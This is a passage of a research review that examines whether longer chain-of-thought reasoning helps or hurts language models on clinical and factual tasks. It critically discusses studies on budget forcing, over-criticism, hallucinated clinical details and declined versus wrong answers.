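A newer study has a similar result and the same weakness. Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, gave both models 162 clinical cases, with and without answer options, and report that wrong answers typically came with longer reasoning. In one surgical case, R1 went through 56 steps, some contradictory, before choosing a wrong answer. In an emergency case, it used 31 steps, mostly to restate the scenario.

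Without answer options, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.4 reasoning steps and got 88.9% of the cases right. R1 got 80.9% right, with an average of 10.7 steps in the paper's table and 13.1 in its abstract. Gemini is a different and newer model, so this comparison doesn't show that brevity helps.

Both models missed the same four questions in both formats, and the clinicians judged 17 of the 18 Gemini answers marked wrong in the format without options to be reasonable alternatives to the official answer. A model may write more about an ambiguous question and still be marked wrong, even if its reasoning is sound.

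### Several attempts at the same question

Researchers can control for difficulty by comparing a model's right and wrong answers to the same question. *ShorterBetter* (2025) tested two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with ten attempts per model at each of 150 mathematics problems. The researchers kept only the problems with both right and wrong attempts. For the same problem, wrong attempts averaged 5,541 tokens longer than right ones in one model and 5,910 in the other. Differences between questions therefore can't fully explain why wrong answers are longer, at least in mathematics.

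*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adjusted reasoning lengths within each competition problem and found that accuracy first rose with length, then peaked and fell. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length mattered mainly on questions that a model got right only some of the time. Accuracy on easy questions stayed high at almost any length, and extra tokens helped little on questions the model couldn't solve.

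*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found both patterns in mathematics questions, which it divided into three groups by how often the model solved them. Harder questions took up to 2.9 times as many tokens, but within each group, correct answers were typically shorter than wrong ones. A model may need more reasoning for a hard question, but an unusually long attempt at that question is still more likely to be wrong.

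But even repeated attempts don't show that the extra length causes the errors. A model that makes an early mistake may reach an implausible result, go back and try again, in which case the error causes the length. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found more unproductive self-reflection in wrong mathematical traces than in right ones of similar length, which would fit this explanation. However, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found no clear difference in self-correction on two other kinds of task, after adjusting for length and item.

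The link between length and error also varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from a peak of 93.3% to 44.4% in its longest group, whereas Qwen3-30B-Thinking still scored 84.4% in its longest group. A length threshold for flagging likely errors may therefore be useless for other models if it is based on R1's traces.

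### Making m1 think again

Huang and colleagues controlled reasoning length by using budget forcing on their m1 models. They inserted "Wait" up to a set number of times within a total limit of 2,048 tokens, then compared the results with the models' first answers. Accuracy improved little, if at all.

The experiment's 2,048-token limit was only about twice the length of a typical m1 training trace. A modest amount of forced rethinking didn't help m1, but the experiment didn't test much longer reasoning.

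Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, for example if forcing corrects 30 answers in a thousand and makes another 30 wrong. Huang and colleagues plot accuracy rather than the number of answers that changed each way, but their examples show that forcing made some correct answers wrong.

One example is a MedQA question about a ten-year-old girl with Turner's syndrome, a genetic condition. A scan shows that the lower ends of her kidneys have fused. The question asks which structure would stop the kidneys from rising to their normal position before birth. The options are the superior mesenteric, inferior mesenteric, celiac and splenic arteries.

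Kidneys form in the pelvis and move up the back of the abdomen. When they are joined at the bottom, the bridge between them catches under the inferior mesenteric artery, which branches off the front of the aorta. The other three arteries branch off higher up, so the fused kidney doesn't reach them.

The model first gave the correct answer, the inferior mesenteric artery, after 253 tokens of reasoning. The researchers then made it reconsider the same question with no new evidence. It went back over the development of the kidneys, produced false anatomy and changed to a wrong answer.

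Huang and colleagues attribute the error to incorrect knowledge in the model. That is plausible, but the model also had enough correct knowledge to choose the right artery the first time. If it can recall both the correct fact and a false one, a second pass is partly another chance to produce either. A single example chosen to illustrate a failure can't show how often the second answer is worse.

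The paper's other example is harder to interpret because it is described in two incompatible ways. The appendix presents it as a correct answer that became wrong when the model was forced to keep reasoning, while the main text presents the same figure as a case where repeated rethinking failed to fix the model's false knowledge.

Forcing a model to keep reasoning can also cause errors outside medicine. In a mathematics example in *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), a model reached the correct answer and kept it through two forced restarts. After the next "Wait", it reconsidered steps it had already settled and switched to a wrong answer.

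*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tested models on the same questions at several thinking budgets. Larger budgets generally helped, but some models lost correct answers at higher budgets. For 86% to 94% of the questions affected, only one model lost the correct answer. The paper concludes that overthinking depends on the model rather than the question. However, chance could produce a similar pattern, because independent random errors would rarely affect the same question in several models.

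### Finding errors that aren't there

Further thinking could be especially risky in fact-checking, because a model told to recheck a true statement may decide it is wrong. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them correct and half containing one factual error. The models had to judge whether each text contained an error and, if so, locate it.

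The researchers tried budget forcing on two 32-billion-parameter models, the medical m1-32B and the general-purpose s1.1-32B. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that contain an error) with recall (the share of errors that the model detects).

| Model | Task | F1 without forcing | F1 with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1-32B | Judging whether the text contains an error | 0.635 | 0.628 |
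| m1-32B | Locating the error | 0.508 | 0.493 |
| s1.1-32B | Judging whether the text contains an error | 0.594 | 0.600 |
| s1.1-32B | Locating the error | 0.311 | 0.332 |

He et al. conclude that forcing longer thinking did not help and made models more likely to invent errors in correct texts, which they call "over-criticism". The first conclusion is fair, since m1 did slightly worse and s1.1 slightly better, and the changes in how accurately they judged whether a text contained an error are small enough to be due to chance.

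The second conclusion may be right, but these scores can't establish it. A model that labeled every text false would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. That is higher than either model's score on the first task, with or without forcing. A model could therefore flag more correct texts as false and still get a better F1. Testing the claim would require the share of correct texts that each model flagged before and after forcing.

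Another experiment in the same paper, in which several AI agents debated each text, gives clearer evidence of over-criticism. With debate, DeepSeek-R1's recall rose from 0.910 to 0.957, while its precision fell from 0.549 to 0.531. Since half the texts were correct, R1 must have wrongly flagged about 75% of the correct ones when working alone and about 84% after debate. Debate increased false positives, but it differs from making one model write a longer trace.

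### When forcing continues for thousands of tokens

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced three small models to think for much longer. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. All the questions were mathematical.

The clearest result comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model normally used 385 tokens per problem and got 82.2% right. Inserting "Wait" raised accuracy to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, but more insertions lowered it to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. The model and the questions stayed the same, so question difficulty can't explain the fall.

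By that point the model was using more than 40 times its usual number of tokens on simple arithmetic. On MATH-500, a harder set, forcing it from its usual 2,657 tokens to about 16,100, or six times as many, lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 78.3%. This smaller drop suggests that the loss of accuracy depends partly on how far a model goes past its natural stopping point, not only on the number of tokens.

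Ghosal and colleagues propose that each inserted "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied. To test this, they sampled several final answers after each insertion and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM-8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as thinking increased from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

A simple mathematical model shows how more spread could first help and then hurt. Imagine that answers lie on a line. Let *d* be the distance between the model's average answer and the best one, and let *v* be the variance of the model's answers plus the variance of the reward curve, which sets how close an answer must be to earn credit. The expected score is then proportional to

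exp(−*d*² / 2*v*) / √*v*.

This is highest when *v* = *d*². If the model's average answer is far from the target, some spread gives it a better chance of landing near it. If the average is on target, *d* is zero and any extra spread lowers the score. The kidney question fits the second case because the model had already found the right answer.

On this basis, Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion caused by randomness rather than better reasoning, which probably goes too far. The model was already right on 82% of the problems, so purely random changes should have ruined more correct answers than they fixed. A five-point gain suggests the model corrected some mistakes. The formula also assumes that answers can be nearer to or further from the target, which makes little sense for a choice between four arteries.

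Huang and colleagues contrast medicine with mathematics, where they say repeated rethinking often helps. These results also weaken that contrast, because rethinking helps in mathematics only up to a point. Still, the model improved on GSM-8K when its reasoning was about three times its usual length, while m1 improved little at up to roughly twice the length of its training traces. That difference could come from the subject, the models or the amount of forcing.

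### Is an inserted "Wait" the same as choosing to think longer?

Forcing a model to rethink by inserting "Wait" may do harm for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary long reasoning. If the model has learned that "Wait" usually comes before a correction, it could treat its previous answer as wrong.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tested whether models write "wait" unprompted more often after an error. They gave models partial solutions to mathematics problems, some with a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. A version of OLMo-3, an open model, wrote it after 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without one. If one solution in ten contained an error, about 24% of the solutions after which this model wrote "wait" would contain one.

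m1 probably learned a similar habit. Kou and colleagues found that models usually pick up the word from training data, and m1 learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. When an experimenter inserts "Wait" after every answer, however, it no longer depends on whether there is a mistake. If the answer is already right, looking for a correction can only leave it unchanged or make it worse.

Being made to continue may matter more than the particular word. Using a neutral word such as "Next" to make a model continue would help separate the two effects, but neither the m1 experiment nor *MedFact* included that comparison.

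Forcing overrides the model's own decision to stop, whichever word the experimenter uses. For this reason, *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), a study of models bidding in auctions, treats forcing as a way to measure reasoning. The researchers made models produce traces of fixed lengths, in which each longer trace began with the shorter one, so they could follow the same reasoning as it developed. To judge how a model would perform in use, they relied on runs in which it stopped by itself.

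Training also affects how well a model performs when forced to keep reasoning. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested mathematics models under the same 2,048-token limit as m1, alternating "Wait" with phrases such as "But hold on". One model trained with the paper's method did better than the alternatives at two, four and six continuations, then got worse at eight, while a comparison model declined throughout.

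The gpt-oss results in *Medmarks* are a better guide to medical reasoning when a model isn't forced to continue, because at a higher effort setting the model still stops on its own. The losses from repeatedly inserting "Wait" are a reason not to make a model continue after it has finished, but they don't show that it would do better at a lower effort setting.

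## Does step-by-step reasoning add or remove invented clinical details?

The evidence is mixed, and most of it measures wrong answers rather than invented details. Telling models to reason step by step lowered most models' scores on tasks built from patient records, but reduced errors on exam-like tests designed to provoke hallucination. Neither of the two largest studies ran a direct test, which would give one model the same records with and without step-by-step reasoning, ask for the same kind of written answer each time, and have physicians count the invented findings.

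In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that 82 of 95 models (86.3%) scored lower when told to reason step by step. By contrast, Kim and colleagues, in the November 2025 revision of their paper on medical hallucination, report that step-by-step prompting significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons, which covered 11 models and seven tasks. The similarity between the two percentages is a coincidence, since one is a share of models and the other a share of comparisons.

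### Ninety-five models on clinical records

Wu and colleagues used 87 tasks based on electronic health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. In some tasks, the model classifies a text, for example by diagnosis. In others, it extracts the conditions or events mentioned in a note, assigns codes, summarises, or answers a question.

Each model did every task under two prompts. One asked for the answer in a fixed format and added "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". The other told the model to work step by step and to give a detailed analysis before the result. Only the final answer counted towards the score. These are the results for the six models with the best answer-only scores, out of 100:

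| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 43.9 | 42.9 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.8 | 40.5 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.0 | 42.0 | −1.1 |

BioMistral-7B, a medical model, had the largest loss, at 9.6 points, or almost half its score. Thirteen models improved, none by more than 2.2 points. The wording of the prompts doesn't explain the losses. The researchers tried four more pairs of prompts on four large open models, and every pair produced a loss of between 1.2 and 3.4 points. But all five answer-only prompts forbade an explanation, so the check doesn't cover a baseline in which the model can reply freely.

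Wu and colleagues also conclude that weaker models' scores fall more, but this is true only when the losses are expressed as percentages. They sorted the models into fifths by answer-only score. The average loss was 5.8% in the strongest fifth and 9.9% in the weakest. Measured in points, the losses in their full results average about 2.5 in each of the four stronger fifths and slightly under 2 in the weakest. Weak models lose a larger percentage because they start from lower scores.

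### Scores can fall without any invention

None of these scores counts invented details. The classification score is accuracy. The extraction score is an F1 score that gives credit only if the model recovers an item together with all its attributes. The score for summaries and question answering is ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model that writes "take it after eating" where the reference has "take with food" loses ROUGE points even though its answer is correct.

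A model can also lose points because the scoring program can't find its answer. For one of their later analyses, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time under the step-by-step prompt, which suggests that others didn't. If an unusable answer scores zero, a model that would otherwise score 44 loses 2.2 points when 5% of its answers are unusable, which is about the same as DeepSeek-R1's entire loss of 2.1 points. The paper's main results don't separate formatting failures from clinical errors, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the typical loss.

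The full results also contain a comparison that the paper doesn't discuss and that points the other way. Qwen3 models can run with their built-in thinking on or off, and Wu and colleagues tested eight sizes in both modes. With thinking on, the model writes a reasoning trace before its reply, even if the prompt forbids an explanation in the reply itself. The five largest scored as follows:

| Model | Thinking off, answer only | Thinking off, step by step | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, step by step |
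|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Built-in thinking, in which the model reasons before it replies, raised the answer-only score in all eight model sizes by roughly 2 to 6 points. It also raised the score under the step-by-step prompt in the five models shown. These gains came on the same clinical tasks where a visible step-by-step analysis usually lowered scores.

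The most informative result is from Qwen3-32B, whose score fell by about 6.5 points with the step-by-step prompt whether thinking was on or off. If reasoning about the record were the problem, the prompt should have had a different effect when the model had already reasoned in thinking mode. The equal loss seems more likely to come from the written reply, such as its format, although the model may also have abandoned correct answers while explaining them.

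The paper's title is therefore too broad in stating that chain of thought fails in clinical text understanding. The results support only the narrower claim that asking for a written analysis before the answer usually lowers scores on these tasks.

### Longer traces and numbers that aren't in the record

Wu and colleagues next asked whether longer traces lowered scores more. For GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and the medical model Me-LLaMA-70B, they sorted each task's answers by trace length in words and split them into tenths. In each tenth, they compared the step-by-step score with the answer-only score on the same items.

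The relative loss grew with trace length in all four models, including from about 5% to about 15% in GPT-4o and from about 5% to about 22% in Me-LLaMA. Answer-only scores also fell as traces got longer, since longer traces tended to go with harder items, but they fell much less.

Comparing both prompts on the same items is clearly better than noting that wrong answers come with longer traces, but it still doesn't show that length caused the loss. A model that gets confused on an item may both write more and answer wrongly, so its step-by-step failures would be among the longest traces. Showing that length caused the loss would require setting it in advance, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues varied the thinking budget.

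The vocabulary analysis bears more directly on invented values. The researchers compared the words in traces for right and wrong answers, excluding every word that also appeared in the text the model had to read. Numbers, units and test abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count and "pft" for pulmonary function test, were more common in traces for wrong answers. Traces for right answers contained more names of diseases and treatments.

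The comparison removes words that appear in the record, so any number left is missing from the record in that form. Some of these numbers may be invented laboratory values, but others could be calculations, normal ranges or the same value written differently. If a note has "platelets 90,000" and the reasoning trace has "plt 90", both "plt" and "90" count as new words, though neither is invented.

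The pattern could also reflect the type of task. If questions full of laboratory results are harder, their vocabulary will appear more often in reasoning that leads to wrong answers, even when the model copies every value correctly. Wu and colleagues take the result to mean that precise quantities and shorthand make step-by-step reasoning more fragile. That is plausible, but someone would have to check the numbers against the records to find out how many were invented.

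They also measured how closely each trace kept to the medical content of the record. A program extracted the medical concepts from both texts, and the researchers calculated the overlap:

overlap = concepts in both texts / concepts in either text.

Suppose a record contains ten concepts. A trace that mentions eight of them and adds two that aren't in the record has an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. If it adds twelve instead, the overlap falls to 8/22, or 0.36. The loss from step-by-step prompting shrank as overlap rose, and also as the trace covered more of the record's concepts, regardless of what else it added.

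This fits the idea that models do worse when their reasoning departs from the patient's case. But a concept missing from the record isn't necessarily invented, because a correct diagnosis that no one has written down yet lowers the overlap with the record as much as an invented symptom does.

### How many traces contained invented content

To check for invented details directly, Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 judge traces from the same four models on three hospital-record tasks, one on predicting death and two on diagnosis. They gave o3 the record, the correct answer and the anonymised responses. It marked a trace as hallucinated if any claim lacked support in the record or was medically false. It also marked incomplete reasoning and omissions of important facts.

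| Model | Change in score over 87 tasks | Traces with hallucination | Traces with omission | Incomplete traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.5 | 7.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.8 | 23.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.0 | 25.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Me-LLaMA-70B | −3.0 | 27.5% | 87.8% | 96.8% |

GPT-4o had by far the fewest hallucinated traces and the largest loss in score. The audit covers only three of the 87 tasks, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that invented content explains the losses. Me-LLaMA's rate is also hard to compare with the others because nearly all its traces were incomplete, and a model that stops early has fewer chances to invent something.

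A clinical expert checked the judge on a random sample of 200 and agreed with 97.2% of its hallucination flags. This is the judge's precision. It doesn't show how many inventions the judge missed. To measure that, its recall, the expert would have to find the inventions independently. The true rate depends on both:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall.

The judge flagged 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces with 97.2% precision, so about 7.5% of traces contained a confirmed hallucination. If the judge caught nine in ten of the traces with hallucinations, the true rate is about 8%. If it caught half, the rate is about 15%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the same assumptions give about 27% and 49%. The published figures are therefore best read as lower limits. The ranking of the models could also change if the judge missed a larger share of some models' errors, for example because those models wrote more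 fluently.

The definition is also broad, covering invented patient findings, false medical facts, and unsupported conclusions about timing or cause. The expert review highlighted, among other errors, cases where the models treated past conditions as current. For example, a trace might describe a patient as having pneumonia when the record mentions only an episode years earlier.

The audit also has no comparison without step-by-step reasoning. The answer-only prompt would leave little to audit, because an answer that gives only a diagnosis contains no blood results to get wrong. Asking for a written analysis creates more places for invented details to appear, which matters if a doctor reads the analysis. But the audit can't show whether the final answers contain more invented details than they would without step-by-step reasoning.

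### Eleven models on tests of hallucination

The positive result comes from a paper that Kim and colleagues released in early 2025 and revised considerably in November. The 86.4% figure comes from the revision, as does the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 87.6% to more than 97% with step-by-step prompting. If the score is the share of correct responses, failures fell by at least three quarters.

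The first version tested an older set of models, including o1-preview, o3-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and three medical models based on Llama. It already described step-by-step prompting as consistently effective, with moderate gains for the newer models. It also described the prompts and scoring. The basic design probably carried over to the revision, since the first version described seven tests and the revision covers seven tasks.

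The tests come from Med-HALT, a benchmark that combines multiple-choice questions from medical exams in the United States, Spain, India and Taiwan, according to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*. Three of the tests measure reasoning. The model has to judge whether a randomly suggested answer is correct in one, recognise that none of the options is right in another, and identify nonsensical questions in the third. The other four test memory for the medical literature. For instance, the model has to give a paper's title from only its PubMed identification number, or a paper's web link from its title.

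The memory tests measure a kind of invention, because a model that can't recall the paper must either make up a title or give no answer. But none of the seven tests checks whether the model added a symptom or a blood result to a patient's case.

The main measure in the first version is called a hallucination score, but it is accuracy in another form. A correct prediction earns 1 point, an incorrect one costs 0.25, and the score is the average. If *p* is the share of correct predictions, then

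score = *p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = 1.25*p* − 0.25.

A model that gets 60% right scores 0.50, and one that gets 80% right scores 0.75. The formula always ranks models by accuracy. It has no separate value for declining to answer and doesn't take the reasoning into account.

Kim and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each response was to the correct answer and to the original question, and averaged the two scores. Step-by-step responses often begin by restating the question, which can raise this average without making the response more truthful.

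Extra steps could plausibly help on the reasoning tests, because a model that examines a suggested answer option by option is more likely to detect an error than one that accepts the answer straight away. The memory tests are more puzzling, because a PubMed number is a catalogue entry and a model can't work out a title from it by reasoning. The none-of-the-above result would also need checking on newer models, because Warner and colleagues found that a test built around that option was one of the few on which more reasoning effort did not improve the gpt-oss models.

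### What could reconcile the two studies

The conflict more likely comes from differences in tasks, prompts and scoring than from the choice of models, because some models appear on both sides. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained from step-by-step prompting in the first version of Kim and colleagues' paper, but lost 2.1 and 1.1 points in Wu and colleagues' tests.

Many record tasks require a model to report what a text contains, while exam questions require it to work out what follows from the text. For example, if a note states that a patient has type 2 diabetes and takes insulin, a correct list of the patient's drugs contains only insulin. A model that reasons about the case may add metformin because patients with type 2 diabetes usually take it. The same association leads to the right answer on an exam question about the best first treatment for the disease. This example is hypothetical,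 but it fits the finding that step-by-step reasoning reduced performance more when traces introduced concepts from outside the record. It also fits the weak effect of long reasoning on PubMedQA, where the model receives the evidence along with the question.

Extraction scoring can also detect invented details that multiple-choice scoring misses. If a note lists four drugs and the model reports those four plus an invented fifth, its precision is 80%, its recall is 100% and its F1 score drops from 1 to 0.89. On a multiple-choice question, inventing the same drug doesn't lower the score as long as the model picks the right option. Wu and colleagues' headline result averages all eight types of task, though, so it doesn't show whether the losses were concentrated in extraction.

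The studies' different baselines may matter just as much. In the first version of Kim and colleagues' study, the baseline prompt was the question alone, and the step-by-step prompt added "Let's think step by step." Many chat models explain their answers without being told to, so this experiment often compares some reasoning with somewhat more. The model writes freely in both conditions. Wu and colleagues instead compare a bare answer in a fixed format with an analysis followed by that format, so almost all the risk of a buried or garbled answer is in the step-by-step condition.

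That difference can explain part of the losses on the record tasks, but not the gains on the hallucination tests. A baseline that already includes some reasoning should make a benefit harder to find, so the gains are good evidence that prompting for step-by-step reasoning reduces wrong answers on those tests.

Both studies are harder to interpret for models that reason unprompted. DeepSeek-R1, o1-preview and the Qwen3 thinking models write a reasoning trace with or without a step-by-step instruction, so adding the instruction tests the effect of asking for a second, visible explanation. The Qwen3 comparison, with thinking on and off under the same prompt, better shows what reasoning does in such models. It found that thinking raised task scores, even on clinical records, but higher scores don't rule out more invented details in the trace.

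### An irregular pulse and a missing operation

In a separate part of the first version of Kim and colleagues' paper, physicians looked directly for invented details. Five models put the events in order, explained the laboratory results and suggested a diagnosis for 20 difficult Massachusetts General Hospital cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked hallucinations in the responses and rated how dangerous each hallucination was.

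In one response, the model reported an irregular pulse among the findings in the emergency department, and the annotators marked this as inaccurate. The error is potentially serious because an irregular pulse can point to atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. A doctor who trusted the summary might order a heart tracing or consider blood thinners for a problem that the patient doesn't have. The phrase wouldn't make a reader suspicious, so they would have to compare the summary with the case report to find the mistake.

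Many of the other published examples are omissions. In one case about opioid use, the timeline left out the patient's history of oxycodone and cocaine. In a case of adenocarcinoma, the model didn't mention a markedly raised lactate level, which can mean tissues are short of oxygen. Omissions can be as dangerous as invented findings, but longer reasoning might well affect them differently.

Whether GPT-4o's timeline for another patient contains an invented detail depends on the definition used. The man had developed weak legs, bruises and loose teeth over several months. One physician objected that the timeline left out a gastric bypass six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. Another objected to how it handled the dates of two visits to the doctor, and a third to findings placed at the wrong time. In their published comments, none of the three mentioned an invented symptom or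 objected to GPT-4o's statement that the tooth loss indicated "possible nutritional deficiencies". However, a judge following Wu and colleagues' instructions could have flagged that statement as an unsupported inference about cause.

The annotators often disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two annotators applied identical labels, their average agreement was 0.27 on the type of hallucination and 0.35 on the level of risk. On average, a pair of annotators shared about a quarter of the type labels they used. Kim and colleagues call this level of agreement moderate.

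Subject to those limits, the rates differed greatly between models. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 24.6% for ordering events, 18.7% for laboratory results and 22.0% for diagnosis. The corresponding rates for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, were 0.25%, 0.25% and 0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not write a long trace before answering, had rates of 0.5%, 0.25% and 0%. Long reasoning may have helped o1, but the Claude result shows that a model could do almost as well without it.

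These figures need some caution. One case in 20 would be 5%, so a rate of 0.25% means the percentages must refer to something smaller than whole cases, such as individual statements. The paper also gives two different diagnosis rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash and acknowledges a possible discrepancy in the data. These problems can't easily explain the large gap between GPT-4o and the two best models, but the order of the best models could be due to chance.

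### Rates from other audits

*Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* reports higher hallucination rates in the step-by-step reasoning of older models. On medical questions from four datasets, the average rate was 35.3% for GPT-4, 56.3% for GPT-3.5, 67.3% for ChatGLM-6B and 78.6% for Vicuna-13B. Stronger models invented less. The results show that step-by-step explanations can still contain false content, but not that writing the steps produced it, because the researchers varied access to retrieved information rather than the amount of reasoning.

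The rates in these audits shouldn't be ranked because the audits used different judges, cases and definitions. GPT-4o's rate was 7.7% when a model was the judge and around 20% when physicians were. A physician may count a missing operation as a hallucination, while Wu and colleagues' judge recorded omissions separately.

In a July 2026 audit, Pan and colleagues report that hallucinations and factual inaccuracies affected more than 74% of responses on average across 15 models. These included reasoning models such as o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025.

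Roughly half of the prompts were in the test because GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had already failed on them. This is a sensible way to expose weaknesses, but it makes the rate much higher than it would be for ordinary questions, so the rate isn't an estimate of how often a model misleads people who ask about their health. The rate also covers more than invented facts, because the detector uses a broad definition of hallucination.

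The high rate shows that using a reasoning model is not enough to prevent such errors on difficult prompts. The audit compares different models rather than the same model with reasoning on and off, so it can't show whether o3 or DeepSeek-R1 would have made more of these errors with less thinking.

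## How can further thinking turn a guess into a confident false answer?

Further thinking can lead a model to a false answer in at least two ways. The model may answer a question when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or it may invent support for an early guess until it treats the guess as a fact. The evidence comes from general-knowledge questions, internet standards and simulated worlds rather than medicine, so it shows how such errors can arise but not how often they occur in clinical answers.

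### Fourteen models without a search engine

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions and varied how long the models thought. SimpleQA contains questions about single, often obscure facts, such as who received a particular award in 2010. FACTS Parametric covers facts that people commonly look up, and FRAMES questions require combining several facts. The models had no search tool, so they had to rely on parametric knowledge, the information stored in their weights.

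The researchers instructed most models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because, with it, both models declined more than 80% of the questions. A grading model marked each response as right, wrong or not attempted, and its marks differed from those of human graders on only 2 of 300 sampled responses. The researchers call every wrong answer a hallucination and report wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declined.

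| Model | Increase in thinking | Accuracy | Change in wrong answers on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | more than 8 times | up 3–5 points on FRAMES at medium effort, then flat | +9 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 300 to 3,300 tokens | no consistent gain | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | more than 8 times | no consistent gain | +12 |
| o4-mini | more than 8 times | almost unchanged | no consistent trend |
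| gpt-oss-20b | more than 8 times | up 3–5 points on FRAMES at medium effort, then flat | +25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | budget of 256 to 2,048 tokens | up more than 6 points on SimpleQA by 1,024 tokens, then flat | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | low to high effort | no consistent gain | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 530 to 1,580 tokens | no consistent gain | more than −12 |

Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B are the clear exceptions, with fewer wrong answers on all three sets when their reasoning was longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had fewer on FRAMES.

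All these comparisons start from a model that is already thinking. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues compare a short period of thinking with none at all, and the results look quite different. These are the SimpleQA figures, with the share of declined questions worked out from the other two:

| Model | Thinking | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% |
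| | about 480 tokens | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | none | 15.0% | 82.4% | 2.6% |
| | about 300 tokens | 22.1% | 40.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% |
| | about 190 tokens | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | 23.0% | 37.5% | 39.5% |
| | about 530 tokens | 25.9% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% |
| | about 620 tokens | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% |

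A few hundred tokens of thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy and reduced its wrong answers. They also halved GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, mostly because it began to decline questions it had been getting wrong. At high effort, GPT-5 mini's wrong-answer rate rose again by more than 15 percentage points but stayed well below the 82% it had without thinking. In the medical tests of thinking budgets, most of the benefit also came early. The paper's title fairly describes long thinking, but these results don't support switching thinking off.

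### From "I don't know" to a wrong answer

Accuracy can rise even when a model gives many more wrong answers. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. After a short reasoning trace, it gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 40. After a long trace, it gets 42 right and 38 wrong, and declines 20. Accuracy across all 100 questions rises from 40% to 42%, but the share of its answers that are wrong rises from 33% (20 of 60) to 47.5% (38 of 80), so someone who receives an answer has much less reason to trust it.

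In this example, 2 of the 20 extra answers are right and 18 are wrong. Thinking longer is worthwhile only if a right answer does more than nine times as much good as a wrong one does harm. That might be true in a quiz, but it is unlikely for questions about drug doses.

Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same question at two thinking levels. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b had declined at the lower level to answer 95.0% of the questions that it got wrong only at the higher level, and had answered the other 5% correctly. On the other two sets, more than 85% of the new wrong answers came from questions it had declined. These percentages are shares of the new wrong answers, not of all the questions the model had declined.

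The two exceptions changed in the opposite direction. In 93.1% of the SimpleQA cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer instead. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figure was 88.8%. So longer thinking made some models more willing to answer and others less willing, while the number of facts they got right changed little.

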